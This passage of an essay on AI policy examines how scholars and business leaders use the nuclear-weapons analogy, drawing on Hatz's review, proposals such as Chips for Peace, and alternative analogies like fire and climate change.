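Analogies have uses besides persuasion. Hatz reviewed 43 works and concludes that scholars use the nuclear comparison in three ways that don't require AI and nuclear weapons to be very similar.

The comparison gives people concepts they can use to assess AI policy. Deterrence theory, for example, sets out the conditions for a threat to work, so critics of mutual assured AI malfunction could say exactly which ones were missing.

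The comparison also shows how a proposed agreement can fail. In a study Hatz describes, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They infer that rivals won't consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. Lescure, who speaks for an American ally, makes a very similar complaint about companies at the top of the class. A government that wants other countries to join an AI agreement would have to answer his complaint, even if he is partly defending Mistral.

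The comparison also widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. Some scholars now cite the Acheson–Lilienthal report when they suggest similarly ambitious controls on AI. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, would have participating countries regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and restrict chip supplies to countries that stayed out.

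Hatz makes a good case that a comparison can be useful when the two things differ, and sometimes because they differ. But her review included only works that examined the nuclear record in some depth and made recommendations for AI. These scholars had presumably decided before they started that the comparison was worth making. The review can't show how often the comparison leads to good advice, or whether the same scholars would have learned more by studying aviation. Some of them also caution that the nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can rerun it to see which decisions mattered.

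Matthijs Maas, a researcher in law and AI, collected more than fifty alternatives in his 2023 survey *AI is Like…*, including fire, the human brain, climate change and first contact with aliens. Makrehchi recommends using the nuclear comparison together with two others, the Industrial Revolution and the spread of computing, because each leads to different policies. The table lists his three, then two from Maas's survey with policies that might follow from them.

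| AI is like | What the comparison emphasises | What it might suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Rare but irreversible disasters | Safety tests, outside audits, export controls |
| The Industrial Revolution | Changes in work and wages | Retraining, wage insurance, competition policy |
| Earlier computing | Many users but a few dominant producers | Open standards, privacy rules |
| Fire | A useful thing that causes constant accidents | The equivalent of building codes and fire brigades |
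| Climate change | Harm that builds up from many sources | A scientific panel, shared targets |

### Can one sentence do the same work?

Business leaders usually make the comparison in a sentence or two, often in answer to a question they hadn't prepared for. Most of these remarks do little of what Hatz describes. When Gates said that AI makes nuclear weapons look like nothing, he told listeners how worried he was but didn't give them a concept they could use or a mistake to avoid.

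A short remark can still prompt useful work by other people. The phrase "something like an IAEA", which Altman and his colleagues used in 2023, was hardly a plan, but it drew a large audience's attention to a specific institution. Critics could then explain which of the IAEA's powers would suit AI and which powers the agency had never had. Hatz cites scholars who were already discussing the IAEA as a model for AI in 2019 and 2021, so OpenAI deserves only part of the credit.

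Amodei's line about selling nuclear weapons to North Korea also started an argument, but a less productive one, because Huang could dismiss the wording without discussing what chips do. Amodei could have said in one sentence that advanced chips are like enriched uranium because a rival needs them and can't easily make them. That would have attracted fewer headlines, but Huang would have had to address whether China could make the chips.
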